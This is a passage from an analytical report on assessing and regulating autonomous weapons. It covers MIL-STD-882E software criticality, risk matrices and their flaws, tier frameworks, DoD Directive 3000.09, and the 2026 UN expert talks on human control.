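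Next, the programme tries to reduce the risk. The best option is a design without the hazard, followed by a design that makes the mishap rarer or less severe. The next choices are engineered features that interrupt a mishap, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on this last group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. For example, instructions to operators would be a poor safeguard on their own against the robot shooting a patrol. An authorised official must accept the remaining risk before the robot exposes anyone to it. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the robot's users must also formally agree.

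The standard gives less guidance on how much protection each class of risk requires. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a car-safety standard to military vehicles and other systems, finds that the military standard does little to define mitigation strategies for particular risk ratings.

### Software control categories

Probability is especially hard to estimate for software. Engineers can count how often a type of brake fails, but most software is written for one application and has no comparable history. For software, the standard therefore also considers how much control the program has over dangerous hardware. It has five control categories:

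| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing can safely intervene to prevent a mishap |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that an operator or another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards |
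| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator's action |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-related information |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than on the autonomy scales. The software doesn't have to choose a target or a route to count as autonomous. A simple timer could belong in category 1 if it set off an explosive charge and nobody could stop it.

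The control category and the severity of the possible mishap together give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how rigorously the programme must check the software. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

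An index of 1 means that the software needs the most work, not that it is unacceptable. If the programme leaves out any of the work required for the software's index, it must record a High risk for index 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 or Low for 4. The manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask an official to accept the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software, whereas in MARA's scoring of Guardium it kept the total down.

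### The patrol robot's firing function

According to a briefing from NDIA, the American defence industry's association, the assessor starts from a known hazard, chooses the control category, looks up the index and then checks whether the team has done the required work.

Take the hazard that the patrol robot's recognition software labels a returning soldier as an intruder and the gun fires. Because the soldier could die, the severity is catastrophic. The control category depends on what happens between the label and the shot:

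| Design | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fires at once | 1 | 1 |
| The robot fires after 60 seconds unless the operator objects | 2 | 1 |
| The robot fires only with approval, and has independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |

The second design belongs in category 2 only if the operator has enough time. In the earlier example of three simultaneous alerts, the operator dealt with only the first in time. During such a rush, the operator could not always use the veto in time, so the software would be in category 1. The standard's note on operator displays says the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response, but it presumably means the reverse.

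Mistakenly putting a lethal function's software in category 2 instead of category 1 wouldn't reduce the testing, since both categories lead to index 1. The mistake would matter for a weapon that could maim but not kill, because category 1 would give an index of 1 and category 2 an index of 2. Requiring approval for each lethal shot lowers the index by only one step, and even then an approval button isn't enough without the independent safeguards.

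Suppose the third design has two barriers: the operator's approval and a radio beacon, worn by friendly soldiers, that keeps the gun from firing. The team does all the work for index 2 and discovers that the software mislabels soldiers seen from behind. An optional appendix rates such defects by the number of barriers that remain before a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High with no barriers left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three, so this defect is a Medium risk. If the team then finds that parked vehicles block the beacon's signal, only the operator's approval remains and the risk becomes Serious.

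The count treats all operators the same, so operators A and B from the earlier trust test would each count as one barrier, although only B caught any wrong recommendations. An assessor could correct this by counting the operator as a barrier only after a crew has passed a test with planted errors.

### Civilian harm and the current edition

The 2012 text requires programmes to consider mishaps that affect the public. But its definition of a mishap doesn't clearly cover people nearby who are killed by the blast when a weapon hits the crew's intended target.

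Change 1, an amendment dated 27 September 2023, partly addressed this. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), it added a definition of civilian harm that covers casualties and damage from military operations. It also listed civilian-harm requirements among those a programme may have to include in a weapon's specification. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment called for considering features that make a weapon safe, abort an attack after launch or adjust the explosive yield. A way to abort after launch would address Harpy's main weakness. However, the changes Hales lists don't include new severity classes or a new matrix, so the ratings still concern mishaps.

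Change 1 appears to be the current edition, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active. A Pentagon working group considered replacing the standard with one from outside government. It identified 31 candidates, found only one that looked viable and rejected that one in December 2022. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force was to prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the working group recommended it and a higher council approved, but no published version appears to exist yet.

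### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

MIL-STD-882E helps weapons programmes manage accidents, but it wasn't designed to help governments decide which autonomous weapons to tolerate. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for that decision. The paper adapts it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, because climate risks also depend heavily on circumstances and on how several factors interact.

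The framework has four determinants of risk:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm. It includes the weapon's autonomy, payload, range and running time, and how reliably it recognises targets.
- Exposure covers whoever and whatever the weapon could reach, such as civilians, nearby troops, bridges, groundwater and data systems. It also covers legal principles that the weapon might violate.
- Vulnerability is how badly the exposed people or things would suffer. Untrained soldiers are more vulnerable, and so are civilians who can't afford to leave or who depend on medical devices.
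- Response is whatever reduces the harm, including remote shutdown, time limits, geofencing (software that keeps a weapon inside a set area), audits and clear liability.

For Harpy, the hazard includes a warhead that nobody can recall. Exposure is very different at a desert air-defence site than in a city whose airport also uses radar. MARA's fourteen indicators would not reflect that difference because none of them covers who is nearby.

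The factors can also make each other worse. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish independent factors that add up, factors that affect each other, and cascades in which one sets off the next. In a cascade, jamming might cut a robot's video link, so the operator would not see that civilians had entered the area and nobody would stop the attack.

Other risks come from outside the weapon. Political pressure may rush it into service before anyone has tested it fully, and armies in a joint mission may follow different rules. Overly strict regulation could also prevent the use of a weapon that would have spared civilians.

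These determinants make a good checklist, but no formula converts them into a severity or a likelihood. Blanchard and colleagues suggest only that all four affect severity and that likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. Two assessors could agree on every determinant and still place the same risk in different parts of the matrix.

### How weak evidence turns a negligible risk into a high one

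The proposed matrix has five severity levels and five likelihood ranges, and leads to four ratings:

| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
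| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The paper's column headings label these values as percentages, which must be a mistake, because reading them literally would understate the likelihood by a factor of 100.

Suppose an army wants to launch Harpy into an area where an airport radar is also transmitting. The assessor puts the likelihood of hitting the airport at 0.15 and classes the harm as serious. The matrix rates this risk as negligible.

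Blanchard and colleagues would then judge the assessor's background knowledge by the available data, the soundness of the assumptions, how well people understand the subject and whether experts agree. In their example, a likelihood in the lowest range that rests on weak knowledge can be treated like one in the next range that rests on strong knowledge. If the 0.15 came from a brochure and a few simulations, the assessor would move one column to the right, and the airport risk would become high.

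Penalising ignorance is sensible, but the size of the penalty depends on the row. Moving from the first column to the second changes the rating for serious harm from negligible to high, skipping "low", while light harm stays negligible. There is also no stated adjustment for medium knowledge. A developer would have a strong reason to argue that its knowledge was strong, so someone independent should make that judgement.

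The first rating is hard to defend even with perfect evidence, because a 15 per cent chance of serious harm is not negligible in any ordinary sense. If the harm included a death, and each launch counted as one exposure, MIL-STD-882E would class the risk as catastrophic and frequent, its worst combination.

Because the exposure is missing, the army could also change the rating by choosing whether to assess one launch or a campaign. If 0.15 is the likelihood of hitting an airport in one launch, the likelihood of hitting one at least once in ten independent launches is about 0.80 (1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.803), which raises the rating for serious harm to extreme.

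### Weighing the risk against a community's values

For Blanchard and colleagues, the matrix is only the first half of the decision. The second half is a community's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will take to get what it wants. They suggest estimating it with a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which weighs a principle against a competing interest:

**Weight = (I × Wₓ) ÷ (C × Wᵧ)**

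*I* is how badly the weapon would interfere with a principle, such as distinction. *C* is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in this case. *Wₓ* and *Wᵧ* are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle, and 1 is the natural point of balance.

Blanchard and colleagues don't assign values, because there is no consensus on the risks and people might see the numbers as arbitrary. Suppose 1, 2 and 4 stand for light, moderate and serious. An assessor might rate Harpy's interference with distinction near the airport as serious (4) and the need to destroy the enemy radar as moderate (2). With equal general weights, the result is 4 ÷ 2, or 2, so distinction prevails. A general who considers the radar a serious threat would enter 4 instead of 2, and the result would be 1, a draw. If the community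 then gave distinction twice the general weight of security, the result would be 2 again.

The formula therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between the general and the assessor, but it does show that they disagree about the radar rather than the weapon.

A more serious objection is that applying the formula to the rule of distinction could make a legal prohibition look like something a sufficiently important interest can outweigh. Weighing harm against benefit suits the proportionality rule, but distinction forbids directing an attack at civilians however useful the attack would be. Blanchard and colleagues say the formula never eliminates the losing principle, but the law already gives stronger protection than that. It would be safer to use the formula only after a reviewer had confirmed that the attack wouldn't break an absolute rule.

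It is also unclear whose appetite for risk counts. A government under missile attack and a family living beneath another country's drones are unlikely to choose the same weights. Blanchard and colleagues want armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to deliberate in a legitimate forum, but admit that defining a global community is difficult.

### Why matrices can rank risks backwards

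Many risk analysts distrust matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends avoiding risk matrices altogether. Several of these problems are easy to find in the matrices above.

Coarse classes hide large differences, which Krisper calls range compression. The "remote" class in MIL-STD-882E runs from 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000, so one mishap can be almost a thousand times as likely as another in the same class. The catastrophic class has no upper limit, so it includes both a robot that kills one soldier and a missile that destroys a full airliner.

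A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order, and the standard's own financial limits give a clear example:

| Possible mishap | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 2 in a million | $20 | Serious |
| B | $9 million | 900 in a million | $8,100 | Medium |

Both mishaps are rated remote, but mishap A is catastrophic and mishap B is critical, so A gets the worse rating even though B's expected loss is about 400 times as large. A board that addressed the highest ratings first would spend its money on the wrong problem. Giving extra weight to disasters is often reasonable, but it can't justify overriding such a large difference in expected loss when A would cost $10 million and B would cost $9 million.

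The inputs are partly subjective as well. One assessor may call an airport strike moderate while another calls it serious. At a likelihood of 0.30, the first would rate the risk low and the second would rate it high. Blanchard and colleagues worry that such differences would confuse developers and make the regulatory system look arbitrary. They still consider a carefully refined matrix effective for choosing safety measures and offer theirs as a starting point.

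They mention several repairs, including fuzzy sets and continuous scales, though neither of these improves the underlying estimate. Fuzzy sets let a value belong partly to two classes. A likelihood of 0.19 would then count as mostly in the first column and partly in the second, so a tiny change in the estimate wouldn't suddenly change the rating. Continuous scales replace the boxes, and the assessor plots each risk as a point with a band around it to show the uncertainty.

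Krisper proposes a fully quantitative assessment instead. This is clearly preferable for a brake or a battery, but targeting software can require an enormous amount of evidence. An army would need about three million patrols without a fatal mistake to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that a robot makes fewer than one such mistake per million patrols. That result could become obsolete if the enemy changed its camouflage.

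A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list of hazards if the assessor keeps the original estimates beside the ratings. An entry could give the probability as between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 per robot lifetime, name the tests behind it and list every risk class the range covers. For a fatal mishap, these would be Serious and High. The board would then know that better evidence could change its decision.

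### Panwar's hierarchy and Shanahan's five tiers

A tier system sorts whole military systems into a few classes, each with its own safeguards. Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into intelligence analysis. He could find no formal risk-management structure for military AI systems anywhere, and he proposes one in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Shanahan, 2024). It builds on an earlier model by Ravi Panwar, a retired general from the Indian Army's signals corps. Soldiers, diplomats, lawyers and weapon designers from several countries refined Panwar's model in unofficial talks, so the tiers below draw on both his hierarchy and their revisions.

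The assessor first decides whether the system is a weapon or decision support, then places it in one of five tiers:

| Tier | Systems | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons with excessive risk | AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons | States don't use them, and may not develop them, for a time or permanently |
| 2 | High-risk weapons | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon | Rigorous testing and the strictest measures to reduce risk |
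| 3 | Medium-risk weapons | A purely defensive autonomous weapon | Rigorous testing and less extensive measures |
| 4 | Critical decision support | A generative model that plans attacks | Thorough testing, and checks for bias and other limitations |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software | Enough testing for the task |

Tier 1 might also include lethal weapons that keep learning after deployment and that nobody can stop. Shanahan knew of no Tier 1 system fielded or in development. He describes the tier partly as systems that an overwhelming number of states and armed forces think nobody should use. Banning it might therefore be relatively easy, but a ban would not affect any weapon now in service.

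The assessor chooses between the weapon tiers by considering predictability, reliability, explainability, transparency and bias. Other criteria are how autonomous the weapon is, whether it is lethal or nuclear, whether its purpose is offensive or defensive, and whether its effects are reversible. The assessor also considers whether the weapon makes the final decision itself, leaves it to another part of a network or belongs to a swarm, and then considers urgency, the maturity of the technology and what would be lost by not using it.

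The method uses no points or weights, so a low value can't automatically cancel a high one, as it can in an additive index. But it also has no rule for resolving conflicts between the criteria. Two experienced officers could choose different tiers from the same facts, and nobody could trace the disagreement to a particular number.

PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, is working on a more detailed method. Its project *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* is due to run until June 2028 and aims to give defence officials practical ways to assess and reduce these risks.

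### Phalanx, Harpy and Reaper in the tiers

Shanahan doesn't place any of the report's three weapons, so the placements below are inferences from his criteria. They also stretch his framework a little, because it covers AI-enabled systems and a weapon can select targets with much simpler software. The second column gives the MIL-STD-882E control category for the software that fires the weapon.

| Weapon | Control category | Tier | Main reason for the tier |
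|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | 1 | 3 | It is purely defensive |
| Harpy after launch | 1 | 2 | It is offensive, lethal and fully autonomous |
| Reaper with a crew choosing targets | 3, with independent safeguards | 2 or 3 | A crew controls it, but it carries out lethal attacks |

Phalanx and Harpy share a control category because the software in both can fire before anyone can reliably prevent a mishap. The tiers separate them by purpose, which matches the common view that shooting down missiles is less worrying than hunting for targets. Reaper is harder to place because its remote control points to tier 3, while its lethal and often offensive use points to tier 2.

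But a defensive purpose doesn't guarantee a low risk of accidents, as Patriot showed when it shot down friendly aircraft. A safety board applying MIL-STD-882E would treat each of those shootings as a catastrophic mishap, whatever the system's purpose. Shanahan would normally put a defensive system like Patriot in tier 3 if it used AI. That allows exceptions, but the assessor would need accident data to know when to make one.

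Another reason purpose is a weak criterion is that it describes what the designers wanted. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that oversight should be based on how a system behaves, not on what it was intended to do. One of its examples is a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This mistake would be just as dangerous in a gun defending a convoy as in a drone searching for one to attack.

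The boundary between weapons and decision support causes the most trouble. If a Reaper crew uses software that recommends targets, the software belongs in tier 4, below every weapon in the framework, including Phalanx. Shanahan says armies may tolerate more risk in this tier than in weapons that use physical force. Yet if a crew approves almost every recommendation, the software has nearly as much influence as if it fired the missile itself. An assessor could measure how often crews reject wrong recommendations and treat the software as part of the weapon if they rarely do.

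### Rating capabilities instead of weapons

Conn and colleagues would not give Phalanx, Harpy or Reaper a tier, because they don't think autonomy determines whether a system is problematic. Landmines cause serious ethical problems without any AI, and decision-support software can greatly increase civilian deaths even though people remain in charge. A regulator who looks only for autonomous weapons may miss this kind of software.

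They start with a capability and consider how people could use it, with facial recognition as their worked example. A weapon could use facial recognition to confirm that a person is a particular target, to find that person in a public place, or to attack everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses. An army could also use it to recognise its own soldiers and avoid shooting them. All four uses might rely on similar software, and any of them might be fully automatic.

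The developer's own file on a particular weapon would cover each stage from research to deployment and list the people responsible at each one. For facial recognition, it would cover whether the software can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it can handle disguises, and whether its training data represents different people accurately. This approach follows aviation, where investigators of a mid-air collision look for mistakes throughout an aircraft's life, not only in the cockpit.

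Harpy's file would concentrate on how it distinguishes one radar from another, and Phalanx's on how it decides that an approaching object is a threat. Reaper's would need an entry for any software that recommends targets, but its ability to follow a route would probably get little attention. These files would be much more informative than a tier, and an engineer could use them to see what to fix.

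It is also much less convenient. The proposed public database would include initial risk assessments and flag high-risk capabilities, but Conn and colleagues provide no severity classes, probabilities or cut-off for "high risk". A minister would get a one-line answer from Shanahan's tiers, but might get several hundred entries, many of them secret, from the files.

A safety board could combine the files with a matrix. It would treat each way a capability might fail as a hazard and rate its severity and probability for one stated use. For instance, the board could derive the hazard of striking an airport directly from Harpy's entry on radar recognition.

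That would still leave out harm that involves no failure. Conn and colleagues point out that a drone with facial recognition might help an army find a terrorist or help a dictator terrorise citizens. If the dictator's drone recognised every face correctly and hit every person it was sent to kill, there would be no mishap to rate on a safety matrix.

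## From a score to a rule on autonomous weapons

A safety rating can't stop a dictator from misusing drones that work perfectly. That requires law. Governments could build a score into a legal rule in at least four ways. They could use it to decide which weapons need closer review, to sort weapons into prohibited and restricted ones, to limit how armies use them, or to tell each other which weapons they have. A score that is good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

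### Four jobs for a score

Suppose a country scores 100 new weapons, and 10 of them have serious problems that only a full review would find. A low threshold flags 40 weapons, including all 10. A higher threshold flags 12, including 7 of the 10. The low threshold is better for triggering reviews, because 30 unnecessary reviews do less harm than missing three weapons with serious problems. The score can be rough as long as its mistakes lead to unnecessary reviews rather than missed ones, so the assessor should enter the highest plausible value where evidence is missing.

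If the same score decided which weapons to prohibit, neither threshold would be acceptable. The lower one would wrongly ban 30 weapons, while the higher one would wrongly ban 5 and permit 3 that should be banned. The score also has to measure the reason for the ban. If states want to prohibit weapons that nobody can control, the score shouldn't include points for long range or weak encryption. Rival governments must also get the same result from the same evidence, because otherwise each will interpret the ban as applying only to the other's weapons.

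Limits on use need minutes, kilometres and kinds of target instead of points. A commander can obey an order to switch a weapon off after 20 minutes, but not an order to keep it below 85 points. The number has to reflect how quickly the surroundings change. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that at least one has arrived *t* minutes after the commander last checked is:

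**Chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/120)**

That is 8 per cent after 10 minutes and 63 per cent after two hours. On a road with a vehicle every five minutes, it is 86 per cent after 10 minutes. One time limit for every setting would therefore be too strict in the desert or too loose in a town.

In reports between states, consistency matters more than precision. Two governments reporting on similar drones have to describe the same mode and payload, and distinguish what they measured from what they assumed. Separate entries work better for this than a total score. If a state leaves the entry for its targeting software blank to keep it secret, everyone can see that the information is missing.

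### Directive 3000.09

The United States already sorts its weapons without a score. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, and may have amended it since. Under the 2023 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These weapons include homing missiles that steer themselves after launch. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised": an operator can watch them and stop them before they cause unacceptable damage.

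The directive doesn't prohibit any of these classes or require a person to approve each shot. Weapons in every class must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't quantify "appropriate".

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before an army receives them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check the plans for testing, the legal review, and whether the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the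 legal review.

Senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, or for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if the supervised weapons target objects, not people. The 2023 edition has a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and another for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

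The table applies these rules to four familiar weapons as if each were a new American project, and compares the results with MARA's 50 per cent threshold. UCLASS again refers to the imagined aircraft whose operator has only a veto.

| Weapon | Class under the directive | Senior review? | Above MARA's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, it defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
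| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes | No |
| Reaper with a crew choosing targets | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| UCLASS | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | Yes |

The directive and MARA give different results only for Harpy, and the directive's result is better. Applying the directive also takes much less information, because the official needs to know only who selects the target, whether anyone can intervene, and what the weapon attacks and defends. A MARA total would add nothing to this decision, and a busy official might take Harpy's low score as a reason to skip the review.

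Individual measurements would be more useful. Reaper stays exempt from senior review even if its crew takes targets from recommendation software and approves nearly all of them, because the crew has formally selected each one. A test with planted errors would show much more about the crew's judgement than the aircraft's class does. The department could require senior review for any semi-autonomous weapon whose crews accept more than a set share of wrong recommendations. Before accepting that a weapon is really "operator-supervised", it could also ask how long operators need to use a veto.

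### Legal reviews and their conditions

A legal reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the type of weapon outright. If none does, the reviewer considers general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The review concerns the weapon's normal or expected use. Singapore made this point to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2026 and said that the law requires a judgement about anticipated effects, not a perfect prediction (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

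Whether to approve an autonomous weapon will often depend on the setting. A reviewer might approve a radar-hunting munition for use over open sea but not near a port where civilian ships use similar radars. An overall score can't express that condition. The reviewer needs the munition's error rate against each kind of radar and a list of the radars used in the test.

Common measurements would help more between countries than within one. States rarely publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure. Two armies could buy the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders wouldn't know whether they had disagreed about the law or tested different things. A shared list of indicators would show where the reviewers differed, though it wouldn't make them agree.

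It could also help with the review of modified weapons, a problem that the experts left open. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, both the United States and France said this subject needs more work. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after each software update could become a shared rule if states agreed how large a change in the error rate requires a new review. This modest use of numbers would be much easier to defend than a limit on a weapon's total score.

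### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The expert group met for 30 days over three years before it adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th after the chair proposed stopping the clock. The text isn't binding. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript, it contains a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement of how international humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on risk reduction and responsibility.

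Because the characterization depends on capability and not purpose, an assessor would have to score a weapon's most autonomous mode, even if the army's rules forbid using that mode. A drone with a camera and a good processor may need only a software update to choose its own targets, and it is unclear from the chair's explanation whether the drone is already "capable" of that.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also described a weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. For example, a drone might find a target, a computer elsewhere might select it, and a missile launcher might fire. None of the three would be an autonomous weapon by itself, so an assessor who scored each machine separately would miss the combination.

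States argued longest over human control. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel objected that this suggests continuous control over the weapon while it operates, and supported "control and human judgment" instead. Singapore said constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Canada wanted people to decide how much control an attack needs, and saw the proposed measures as options that depend on the context. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

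The Red Cross took a position between these. It told the group that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in each attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It considered every measure in the draft a minimum, including limits on the kinds of target and on the time and place of an attack. It also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, which would leave armies a lot of freedom in applying the measures.

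According to Italy, the adopted text allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. That phrase is broad enough to include a crew that picks Harpy's search area and then loses contact with the weapon, but it does not specify whether such a crew exercises enough control.

The measures to reduce risk cover several stages of a weapon's life. They rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The prediction test for commanders of patrol robots would suit this requirement. But the text now gives assessors less to work with than earlier drafts did. Armenia was still welcoming safeguards on reliability and bias on the Thursday of the last week, according to that day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer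 Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Of these, an engineer could most easily measure predictability and reliability.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, adds that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and it refers only to international humanitarian law where drafts had referred to international law as a whole. The chair had already cut one paragraph from the draft because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

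Without rules on design, a state could develop a weapon that nobody could control and face a legal question only when it wanted to use the weapon. An early score would then be less useful, since its main advantage over an investigation is that it can come before the harm.

### Two tiers and a two-year mandate

Most treaty proposals have two tiers, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons completely and restrict the rest. These tiers are legal categories, unlike Shanahan's five risk tiers, which guide how much testing a system gets. Switzerland told the group that it would judge the September text partly by whether it kept the two-tier structure.

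The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has one of the clearest versions. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Only the ban on unpredictable weapons would need a measurement, and states would have to agree on what to predict and how often a prediction may fail. A weapon that targets people directly would be banned even if it had a small warhead or a short range.

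States seeking a treaty hoped that the Review Conference in November 2026 would start negotiations. Their number had grown to 76 by September, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria argued that another round of discussions would solve nothing, and wanted a protocol separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate.

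Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It also said that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form it takes. A common threshold on any score would be hard to reconcile with leaving that decision to each state.

The American position was more mixed. The United States praised the characterization and the paragraphs on human judgement, but said the experts would need several years, more sessions and specialised subgroups to develop an instrument. It also proposed voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply the law to these weapons. India also wanted a forum for sharing national practice. Neither mentioned scores, but a common reporting sheet would fit these proposals better than it would fit a ban. The United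 States and Russia were closer together on binding rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that both favoured national guidelines.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have blocked the proposal.

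The compromise was a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument about applying international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. According to A News, they are due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and a binding protocol remains possible. The president expected the work to clarify which weapons the law prohibits and which it permits under regulation, so the two tiers are still on the agenda.

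The UN General Assembly is another forum besides the convention. In October 2026, one of its committees approved a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution had the support of 163 states. No single country can veto a treaty process in the General Assembly, but the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out of it.

### Sauer's case for a duty

Frank Sauer, one of MARA's five authors, later argued for a rule that doesn't depend on any threshold. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he calls for a legally binding duty to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. He considers the attempt to define a category of autonomous weapons misconceived from the start.

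Older arms control often worked by defining and counting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe relied on counts of military hardware. Sauer thinks this method fails for autonomy because armies can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and nobody can see from the outside how much a weapon depends on people. He therefore wants a qualitative approach, in which states would agree on which decisions people must make, especially in selecting and attacking targets, rather than on which machines an army may own.

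This is a different project from MARA, but not quite a retraction, because MARA had left any legal limit to politicians. Sauer wasn't against every scale either, since he had co-written the 2018 report that attached legal judgements to Sharkey's five levels. But a duty of human control applies equally to a weapon with 40 points and one with 100, so the total has no legal role.

Sauer argues that states find such a duty hard to accept because it needs new diplomatic language and because autonomy has unusually high military value. States could give up blinding lasers with little loss because few armies needed them. But in almost every kind of weapon, autonomy could speed up reactions, reduce dependence on radio links and let one operator control many machines.

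He answers that the advantage won't last. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and hackers can steal it. By the time he wrote, 38 countries had armed drones and 12 had used them in strikes. He concludes that the great powers have a selfish reason to accept limits. Judging by their positions in 2026, the United States and Russia seem unpersuaded.

### Why control depends on the attack

Human control over a weapon depends on the circumstances of each attack, while a score describes only the machine. Sauer accepts that people remain in control of a frigate's defensive system that selects its own targets, provided it fires only at incoming missiles and the crew switches on its autonomous mode for short periods on the open sea. For an AI-assisted tank gun in a city, he would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shot.

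MARA gives Phalanx the same score whether its ship is in mid-ocean or moored beneath the approach to a civilian airport. Scoring each use separately would make sense for a legal reviewer, but it would not work as the basis for a treaty, because a navy can move a ship in a day and no other government could keep the scores up to date.

Sauer's solution combines control by design with control in use. Control by design is a minimum standard that every weapon would have to meet for how people and machines work together. Control in use covers what else a commander must do, which would depend on the circumstances. Indicators such as the time available for a veto could help define the minimum standard. Control in use would need judgement each time, though hard limits on time and area could support it.

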